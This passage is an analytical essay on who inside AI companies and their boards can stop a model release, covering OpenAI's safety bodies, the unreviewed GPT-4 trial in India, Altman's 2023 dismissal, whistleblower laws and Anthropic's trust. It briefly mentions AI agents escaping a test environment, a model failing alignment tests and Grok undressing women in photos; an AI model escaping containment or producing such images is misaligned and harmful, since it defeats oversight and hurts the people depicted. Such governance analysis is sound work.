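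Company publicity biases the record in the other direction. Anthropic wrote a report of more than 200 pages about a model it wasn't selling to the public, and Moonshot published its test scores with and without the hacking data. Companies have much less reason to announce that they overruled their own experts. Suppose companies overruled objectors in 40 of 200 cases, then publicised 10 percent of those overrides and 40 percent of the decisions that went the objectors' way. The public would see 4 overrides among 68 cases, or about 6 percent, although the true rate was 20 percent. Leaks and publicity both affect the real record, and there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out.

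The apparent rate of overrides also depends on which decisions count as contested. Engineers settle many objections among themselves by fixing the problem, and including those would make the rate look much lower. Counting only disputes that reach the chief executive would probably make it look higher, since the easy ones rarely get that far.

A company could produce a real estimate by recording every ethical objection and having an outside auditor examine a random sample. If the auditor drew 50 of the 200 decisions in the example, the estimate would usually fall within about ten percentage points of the true rate. The estimate would still leave out objections that staff decided weren't worth raising.

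## Who inside the company can stop a release

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can usually tell someone, but what happens next depends on whether anyone who agrees with her can stop the release. Companies often write that safety staff "review" or "sign off on" releases, and those words can refer to three different powers.

### Advising, delaying and stopping

If a reviewer can only advise against a release, the people in charge can release the model anyway. The two Google reviewers who wanted to block Bard in 2023 could only advise.

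Someone with the power to delay a release can hold it until a test finishes or a report is ready, but somebody else decides how long that may take. When Mira Murati reportedly told OpenAI's safety testers in 2024 that GPT-4o's release date couldn't change, they had no power to delay it themselves.

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. Whether someone has it depends on what happens when the chief executive disagrees. If the chief executive can overrule a safety officer who blocks a launch, the officer can only delay it. If the chief executive can't overrule her but can replace her, she can stop the launch as long as the chief executive would rather wait than fire her. That still gives her some power, because a company would struggle to explain firing its safety officer the week before a launch.

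The people who notice a problem also need to be able to act in time. A rule that only an executive can end a test may work well for a launch planned months ahead, but badly when AI agents are getting out of their test environment at three in the morning.

### A test for a real stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people or institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Whoever holds this power must also answer for failing to use it when they should have. On this definition, warning, auditing and publishing reports don't amount to control. An off switch counts only if somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it.

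They want companies to state publicly who can say no, and they think a credible answer has four parts:

1. A decision owner, meaning a named person who has the authority to decide and can be asked about the decision afterwards.
2. The date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so.
3. A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged.
4. A stop that somebody has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or an honest admission that neither has happened.

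A company may stop many releases because its reviewers are alert, or because its earlier work is so poor that they keep finding serious problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore prefer to know how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before anyone had to stop a release.

A company could meet the fourth part by running something like a fire drill. It could plant a fake test result showing that a model about to launch is dangerous, tell only the observers that it is fake, and time how long the launch takes to halt. If nobody acts on the result for four days, the company has found a weakness in its process with little harm done.

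But a company could pass the whole test and still leave objectors powerless. The chief executive could be the named person, with a start date, a published number and a launch he once cancelled. That would show that the company can cancel a launch, but not that anyone can stop one he wants to go ahead with. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this elsewhere in their paper, where they call for challenges to come from people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts.

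### How the main companies compare

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is mostly advisory. When GPT-4o launched in 2024, the group received a scorecard of the model's risks and advised leaders, according to Sun Journal. It can now ask for more testing, which may delay a launch, but the chief executive can still decide without the group.

OpenAI has nevertheless shown that it can stop a release. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model scored poorly on alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so it gave up a valuable product. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic.

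This is a case of OpenAI stopping a release, with a known date and reason. It is unclear who made the decision, because Jain may have made it, recommended it or only explained it. We also don't know whether she could have cancelled the launch if Sam Altman had wanted to proceed. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but says it is "idiotic" to rely on private companies to keep making such decisions, since they have every financial reason not to.

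Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger on paper because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models and, as a co-founder, is hard to push out, but he also has much to gain from the company's success. There is no public example of him refusing a release that Amodei wanted, possibly because the two have agreed or settle their differences privately.

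The other three companies are less precise about who decides. The table lists each company's framework alongside one occasion when the company stopped or held back something.

| Company | How the framework identifies the decision-maker | A stop the company has used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By title | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | By title | Withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, April 2026 |
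| Google DeepMind | As a group | Paused Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 |
| Meta | As a group | Paused teenagers' access to AI characters, January 2026 |
| xAI | By role, for particular risks | Limited Grok's image tools, January 2026 |

Google, Meta and xAI acted after public complaints about features that people were already using. All five companies can evidently stop when their leaders want to. None of their frameworks gives any employee, except possibly Anthropic's officer, the power to halt a release against the chief executive's wishes, and none commits the company to publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge.

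### The GPT-4 test in India

Even a review board with the power to block releases can't stop one if the company doesn't submit the model for review. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's prior approval.

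The story became public when Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, told Roose (2024), a New York Times reporter, that some OpenAI employees believed a new version of Bing in India contained the unreleased model. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

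Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. The version of the article republished by NZ Herald contains only this denial.

After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight", a limited trial with real users, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand, and said the board approved it later.

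Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, so it was fairly weak evidence on its own. Microsoft's admission is much stronger evidence because the company had already committed itself to the opposite story and had nothing obvious to gain by changing it. The admission establishes that the trial took place without prior review, but not who at Microsoft approved it or whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it in advance.

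OpenAI's directors seem to have been poorly informed about the safety board's work. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the Indian trial.

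If this is right, it is mildly encouraging about the safety board. Two of the three additions lacked the board's approval, so it apparently didn't approve everything automatically, although it may not have reviewed those two yet.

Several witnesses testified about the board in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, said the model in India hadn't posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the company needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" before its models became more powerful. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that reaching the company's goals probably required a lot of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" it handled safety better than Musk's own company, xAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting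 OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports both concessions.

Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the directors had little confidence that they could make informed decisions with the information they received. TechCrunch lists the Indian trial among the red flags that came before the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that Kwon's and Altman's accounts "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters,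 2026) also reports the exchange.

Murati could testify to what Altman told her, but not to whether he believed it. He might have misunderstood a lawyer. An OpenAI representative has since dismissed the matter as minor, and Altman defended his honesty in general terms when he testified (Fortune, 2026). The verdict doesn't help decide between Murati and Altman, because the jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue (The American Lawyer, *Litigators of the Week*, 2026).

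The Indian trial was probably a bypass rather than an override, because nobody is known to have objected before it started, and the people whose job was to object didn't know about it. A bypass is worse in one respect, since a leader who overrides an objection has at least had to hear it.

Both episodes suggest that a review board's right to refuse a release isn't enough if staff can still launch without its approval. A company could require that approval in the software it uses to release models, so that engineers can't give a model to outside users, even in a small trial, until the board has entered its approval. Any exemption would then come from the board, and nobody would have to take an executive's word for what the lawyers had said.

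### Ethics staff who have to rely on persuasion

Most people who raise ethical objections inside technology companies don't sit on any board. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners about their work.

The interviewees described three main obstacles. Their companies focused on product launches, so it was hard to make ethical work a priority if it might slow a launch. Managers rewarded progress on measurable targets, and a harm that hasn't happened is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, so a worker who had spent a year winning over a product manager might have to start again with a new one.

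These relationships mattered because the staff had little formal power. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to promote their cause around the company much as a founder promotes a start-up. They relied on influence and personal charisma, often at personal risk. The researchers found that this risk could be especially acute for workers from marginalised backgrounds, whom the field aims to protect.

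An ethics worker without formal authority to stop a release may still get a feature changed by being persuasive and well liked. The same objection might fail if it came from a shy colleague or someone who joined last month. Formal authority would make the result depend less on who notices the problem.

Twenty-five interviews can show how these obstacles work but not how common they are. People who feel frustrated may be more willing to talk to researchers, and managers might have described the same disputes differently. The interviews also predate most of today's safety frameworks, and a team that tests for biological weapons under one of them may have more influence than the ethics staff Ali and colleagues met. But Victor Frimpong's 2026 comparison of four companies, based on public documents, also concluded that ethics teams could often advise but not challenge decisions. The two studies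 have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement a little more convincing.

### Getting past an executive who says no

An employee whose boss rejects her objection may be able to take it to the chief executive, an internal hotline, the directors or a government agency.

Taking a concern to the chief executive doesn't always help. Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo's advice was about the company's general direction rather than a particular release, so ignoring it wasn't an override. But agreement without action can be harder for an employee to deal with than a refusal, because there is no decision to appeal.

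OpenAI told Roose in 2024 that employees could also use an anonymous "integrity hotline". Anonymity is useful, but if only four people ran a test, an executive who reads a complaint about it could quickly guess who wrote it.

Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to lose all of his equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up by far the largest part of his wealth.

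The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork, and released former employees from it. Altman wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have", according to Fortune (2024). Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. His signature supports his admission that he should have known, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

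The following month, current and former employees asked companies, in an open letter about AI risks, for an anonymous way to raise concerns. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised them without charge, pointed out that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal conduct, while releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. These employees can report the danger to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence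 that it would have punished her even without the report.

The largest developers must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. So a chief executive can't lawfully keep a qualifying report from the directors by ignoring it.

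But many of the objections in the best-known cases wouldn't qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who warned that Grok would undress women in photographs would have to rely on other laws. The new protection is also limited to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a product engineer who happens to find a dangerous result, may not be covered.

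Quarterly reports to directors can also come too late to stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. If an employee reported a danger just after one quarterly report, both the model and its successor could launch before any director had to be told about it. The directors might then have the power to act, but SB 53 doesn't require them to. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for some violations, but doesn't approve models before release.

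New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't have a whistleblower section like California's, but employees can use New York's general labour law, which is broader in some ways. That law protects former employees and many contractors as well as current staff, and it covers any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, however many people might be hurt. However, whistleblowers normally have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, and the employer doesn't have to pass the warning to its directors.

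A 2019 EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give the worker feedback within three months. Since August 2026 the directive's protections have covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers can also report directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office opened a channel for this in November 2025. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, the directive protects workers who go to the press.

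The directive has the limitation Lessig described, since it protects reports of breaches but not of dangers a company has lawfully accepted. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice go further by committing not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. It's unclear how much European law would help someone who works for an American company in San Francisco, where many of the relevant decisions are made.

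These laws make it safer for employees to pass on a warning and harder for executives to claim that nobody told them. None of them gives the employee, or the person who receives the report, the power to stop a release.

### Would more vetoes cause paralysis?

Rosenbacke and colleagues mention two models for giving more people the power to stop a release. Before a rocket launch, the controller asks each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull the "andon cord" to stop work, and nobody may punish them for it.

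Giving more people a veto stops more dangerous releases, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose ten people can each block a release, and they judge independently. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly blocking a safe release, together they will block about 40 percent of safe releases. If each has only a 30 percent chance of spotting a dangerous release, one person alone will miss most of them, but at least one of the ten will object 97 percent of the time.

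Requiring a second person to agree before a stop takes effect would remove most of the false alarms.

| Rule | Safe releases blocked | Dangerous releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who can block alone | 5% | 30% |
| Ten reviewers, any one can block | 40% | 97% |
| Ten reviewers, any two can block | 9% | 85% |

Real reviewers aren't independent, because they read the same test results and talk to each other. So these figures overstate how many false alarms extra reviewers would add and how many more dangers they would catch. A rule that requires two people to stop a release also fails when only one person understands the problem, which is quite likely with a new kind of model.

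Reviewers may also refuse too often because they can be blamed for approving a model that hurts people, while patients will never know that a blocked model would have helped their doctors. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. There is good evidence that surgeons do this. In 2003, the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgery death rates in the early 1990s, hospitals and surgeons responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose health got worse as a result.

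Judging reviewers on their reasoning at the time, rather than on the outcome, would reduce the temptation. The company could also require a reviewer who blocks a release to write down what harm she expects and what evidence would change her mind. For example, she might write that the model gave working instructions in 6 of 50 attempts and that she'll approve it once it gives none. The engineers would then know what to fix, whereas an objection like "I'm not comfortable with this" could hold up a launch indefinitely.

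When a worker on a car assembly line pulls the andon cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of its section. An AI company could copy this by letting any tester pause a release for 48 hours, after which the pause would end unless a senior reviewer renewed it. A mistaken pause would delay the release by two days. The senior reviewer would have to be someone the chief executive couldn't simply overrule, because otherwise testers would have only another way to delay a release, not a way to stop it.

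At present, mistaken releases look like a more urgent danger than paralysis. OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September 2026, a pace that Gangwar called "breakneck". A company can lift a mistaken stop the following week, but it can't always undo a mistaken release, and Moonshot can't recall its downloadable models at all.

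## Boards, trusts and controlling shareholders

A chief executive can overrule almost anyone who works for him, so an objection he has rejected can succeed only if someone above him takes it up. At each company, it therefore matters who above the chief executive can stop a release and who can dismiss him.

A company's legal documents answer both questions, but the answers can mislead because someone with the legal power to make a decision may be forced to reverse it. Directors may have the right to dismiss a chief executive but have to take him back within a week if staff and investors side with him, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

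### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's profit-making business, and investors had no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board. The board's six members were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back.

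Several of them explained the decision under oath in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She said it began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another.

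McCauley blamed Altman's behaviour for "repeated crisis events". She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony in the most detail.

The directors also complained about things they hadn't been told. Toner said she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, because she was used to the board not being very informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). The directors also hadn't been told about Microsoft's unreviewed trial of GPT-4 in India. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said Altman didn't tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI has said he held it only temporarily and had no financial interest in it.

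Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." The lawyer then said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman rejected the accusation in general in these answers but didn't explain any particular omission.

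Several people who worked closely with Altman have now made similar complaints under oath, which is fairly strong evidence that the directors sincerely distrusted him. It is weaker evidence that he lied, because the directors had compared notes in 2023. Sutskever has also said that much of the material in his memo came from Mira Murati, so his memo and her testimony partly share a source. Toner and McCauley, for their part, lost their board seats because of the dispute. The jury did not have to decide whether the complaints were true.

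### Was it about safety?

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found that the cause was a breakdown of trust. It found that the decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although many people had assumed that the directors were trying to stop something dangerous. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

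The directors who commissioned this review owed their seats to Altman's return, and OpenAI never published the full report. But the finding about safety fits the testimony, since neither Toner nor McCauley is reported to have said that the board was trying to block a particular model. The board therefore did not dismiss Altman to uphold an ethical objection to a release.

It still had a lot to do with safety more broadly. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they were providing meaningful oversight just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". A board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether the next release is safe, and its only remedy may be to replace him.

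### Why the directors lost

Almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The threat was credible because Microsoft had publicly offered Altman a job and was ready to hire his colleagues. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested $10 billion that year and supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models. Other investors also pressed the directors to reinstate Altman.

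The employees had money at stake too. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders", who will tend to pull a company towards profit and away from its social mission.

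But the petition is a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report on SarkariForms. Sutskever also signed, days after voting to dismiss Altman, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Once most employees have threatened to leave, even a colleague who agrees with the board has a reason to join them, because the company may soon collapse.

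The directors made this worse. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without warning important partners, completing an inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company. The board had given staff almost no explanation for its decision, and McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

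A better-prepared board might have published its evidence and had a permanent successor ready, but it would still have faced a rich company willing to hire everyone who disagreed with the board. Preparation can't fully solve that problem, because most of an AI company's value comes from staff who are free to leave.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override a company's investors for the sake of its mission and answer to nobody but themselves. Fried and Reiter argue that these guardians may do too much, harming both the investors and the mission, and not only give in to investors, as critics usually worry.

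When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed, and then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they had wanted to prevent.

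Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman stayed, all but one of the previous directors left, and several safety-minded researchers later founded competitors. Campbell also testified that the new directors worried her because they had less safety experience than their predecessors.

Two cases can't show how often guardians fail. We also don't know what would have happened if OpenAI's directors had done nothing. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, and a board that tolerated being misled would have provided little protection. The episode shows more clearly that dismissing a popular chief executive is a very disruptive way to influence him. Delaying a single release by six weeks is unlikely to make hundreds of people resign. A board that can stop a release may therefore have more practical power than one that can only dismiss the chief executive.

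### OpenAI's present structure

OpenAI's directors have had both powers, at least on paper, since the company reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. After the change, the foundation held about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft about 27 percent. But only the foundation can choose the company's directors, because it holds a special class of shares.

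The company's directors can dismiss Altman, and if they won't, the foundation's directors can replace them with people who will.

The power to stop a release belongs to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own safety framework would permit the release. This wording comes from OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state.

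This is the clearest written power at any of the big AI companies to stop a model over the chief executive's objections. It also covers harms that the safety framework leaves out, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions.

California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, agreed not to oppose the reorganisation on several conditions. The most important ones protect the committee:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
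- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more of the foundation's directors had to serve on its board alone.
- OpenAI must warn California before making any material change to the committee's powers, and give 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to choose the company's directors.

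The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the reorganisation, called the rule about profits and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The rule about profits is harder to enforce than it sounds, because a director who believes that OpenAI must stay ahead of its rivals to fulfil its mission can vote for a risky launch without mentioning shareholders. The notice requirements give California time to object or go to court, but don't oblige OpenAI to wait for the state's approval.

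The committee's independence is another concern. Zico Kolter, who chaired it when the new structure took effect, had defended the o1 launch, so employees who thought that model unsafe might hesitate to bring him later objections. Most of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. In October 2025, Altman sat on both boards.

Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current directors and that they were no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He didn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thought a structure like this should work for decades, under future directors. He also suspected that Altman might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it made it hard to sell shares to the public.

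Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control over OpenAI "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This overlooks the nonprofit directors' attempt to do so in November 2023, but their failure supports his broader point. Directors would probably face more pressure today, because OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, about ten times the figure in the 2023 share sale.

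The committee's power over releases is less convincing because it hasn't visibly used it. It isn't clear whether the committee had any part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Until it blocks a launch that Altman wants, outsiders can't know whether he would accept the decision or how the staff would react.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its directors. The trustees may not have a financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders hoped that directors chosen by the trust would find it easier to put safety ahead of profit.

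Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that after Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public in November 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in an ordinary vote. But Anthropic disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, that a company belonging to the seven co-founders would control 50.1 percent of that vote. The founders can therefore fill all three seats if most of them agree. If they don't, their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders.

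*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's founders had about 240 million shares before the sale. Together, they owned roughly a tenth of the company. Their 50.1 percent of the votes comes from a single special share with no claim on profits. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and they can do so without losing any votes.

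The trust's four seats make it the main check on Dario Amodei, but it can't stop a release directly. The trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to block it, or replace the directors they had appointed with people who would. They might not have time to do this, since the trust normally sees risk reports only after the release decision.

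A vacancy can also deprive the trust of its majority. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out. The board's other three seats were held by Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. Amodei could have broken a three-to-three tie over a release, because the chief executive has the casting vote unless he has a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably have been such a conflict.

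It is also unclear how much the trustees know about AI safety. The trust's first members, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, who founded a research group on making AI safe. By October 2026 it had one empty seat and four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees may still be good at spotting a chief executive who avoids awkward questions, which is what OpenAI's directors said they needed to do.

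### Who can get rid of the trust?

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 account of the arrangement, Anthropic disclosed a "failsafe" that allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic reasoned that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting.

Fried considers this "kill switch" the main improvement on OpenAI's structure. The trustees know they could lose their jobs if they go too far, so they have a reason to compromise before a dispute escalates. But he and Reiter accept that it also makes the trustees less able to fulfill their purpose of resisting investors when a great deal of money is at stake.

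The founders' new votes may have changed who can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could do so. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited matters. If he is right, the trustees may now need to worry about the founders and employees rather than outside investors.

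This matters because OpenAI's chief executive and staff had to threaten to destroy the company to defeat its board in 2023, while the same coalition at Anthropic might be able to win by voting. A vote would be much less chaotic, but it would also make it easier for a popular chief executive to defeat the trustees when the trustees were right.

The exact thresholds matter a good deal, but in early October Anthropic still hadn't published the agreement that governs the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that such an agreement could leave the trustees with little practical power even if nobody intended it. Standing up to people with an enormous financial incentive is hard, and a small drafting mistake might be enough to leave the trustees unable to do it.

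The trust has no expiry date, but the founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days. The trust would still choose four directors, and ordinary shareholders would choose the other three because the founders could no longer outvote them.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The remaining companies have no trust or foundation that could overrule the people who control them. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has about 60 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. At that ratio, someone who owns just over an eleventh of a company's shares can outvote everyone else. Zuckerberg has repeatedly voted down outside shareholders' proposals to give every share one vote.

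Meta's directors could in theory stop a chatbot or dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can replace them. If he did refuse parental controls for AI companions in 2024, as one employee's message suggests, nobody at Meta was in a position to insist on them.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has shares that carry ten votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, but neither runs the company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is an employee they could remove through the board. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to Pichai. Someone who objects to a Google model can therefore appeal to several people above Hassabis, although they may all want to beat OpenAI.

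Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. He held nearly 80 percent of SpaceX's votes, according to press reports in 2025. He also runs the company, so a safety employee who objects to a change in Grok has nobody above Musk to appeal to. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, which suggests that the status offers little protection when one person controls the votes.

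| Company | Who above the chief executive can stop a release | Who can dismiss the chief executive | How that control can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The company's board, which the foundation chooses | The foundation gives up its special shares, after notice to California |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust chooses | The board | A large majority of votes changes the trust; the founders' share ends when too few of them remain |
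| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it | In practice, only Zuckerberg | He sells or converts enough shares |
| Alphabet | The board | The board, which Page and Brin can replace together | They sell or convert enough shares |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The board, but Musk can replace it | In practice, only Musk | He gives up his voting majority |

### For and against founder control

The best argument for giving founders extra votes is that shareholders may punish caution. When a chief executive delays a model, the company loses revenue immediately, but its accounts never show the disaster he may have prevented. If shareholders can replace him, they may choose somebody who will launch on time. A hostile buyer could also acquire the company to drop its safety rules. Two people told The Information that Anthropic's founders were to receive extra votes partly to insulate them from this kind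 of pressure.

Anthropic announced its six-week delay ten days after the share sale closed. Amodei could do so knowing that public shareholders could not remove him. The shares rose, so he turned out not to need the protection, but he couldn't have been sure beforehand.

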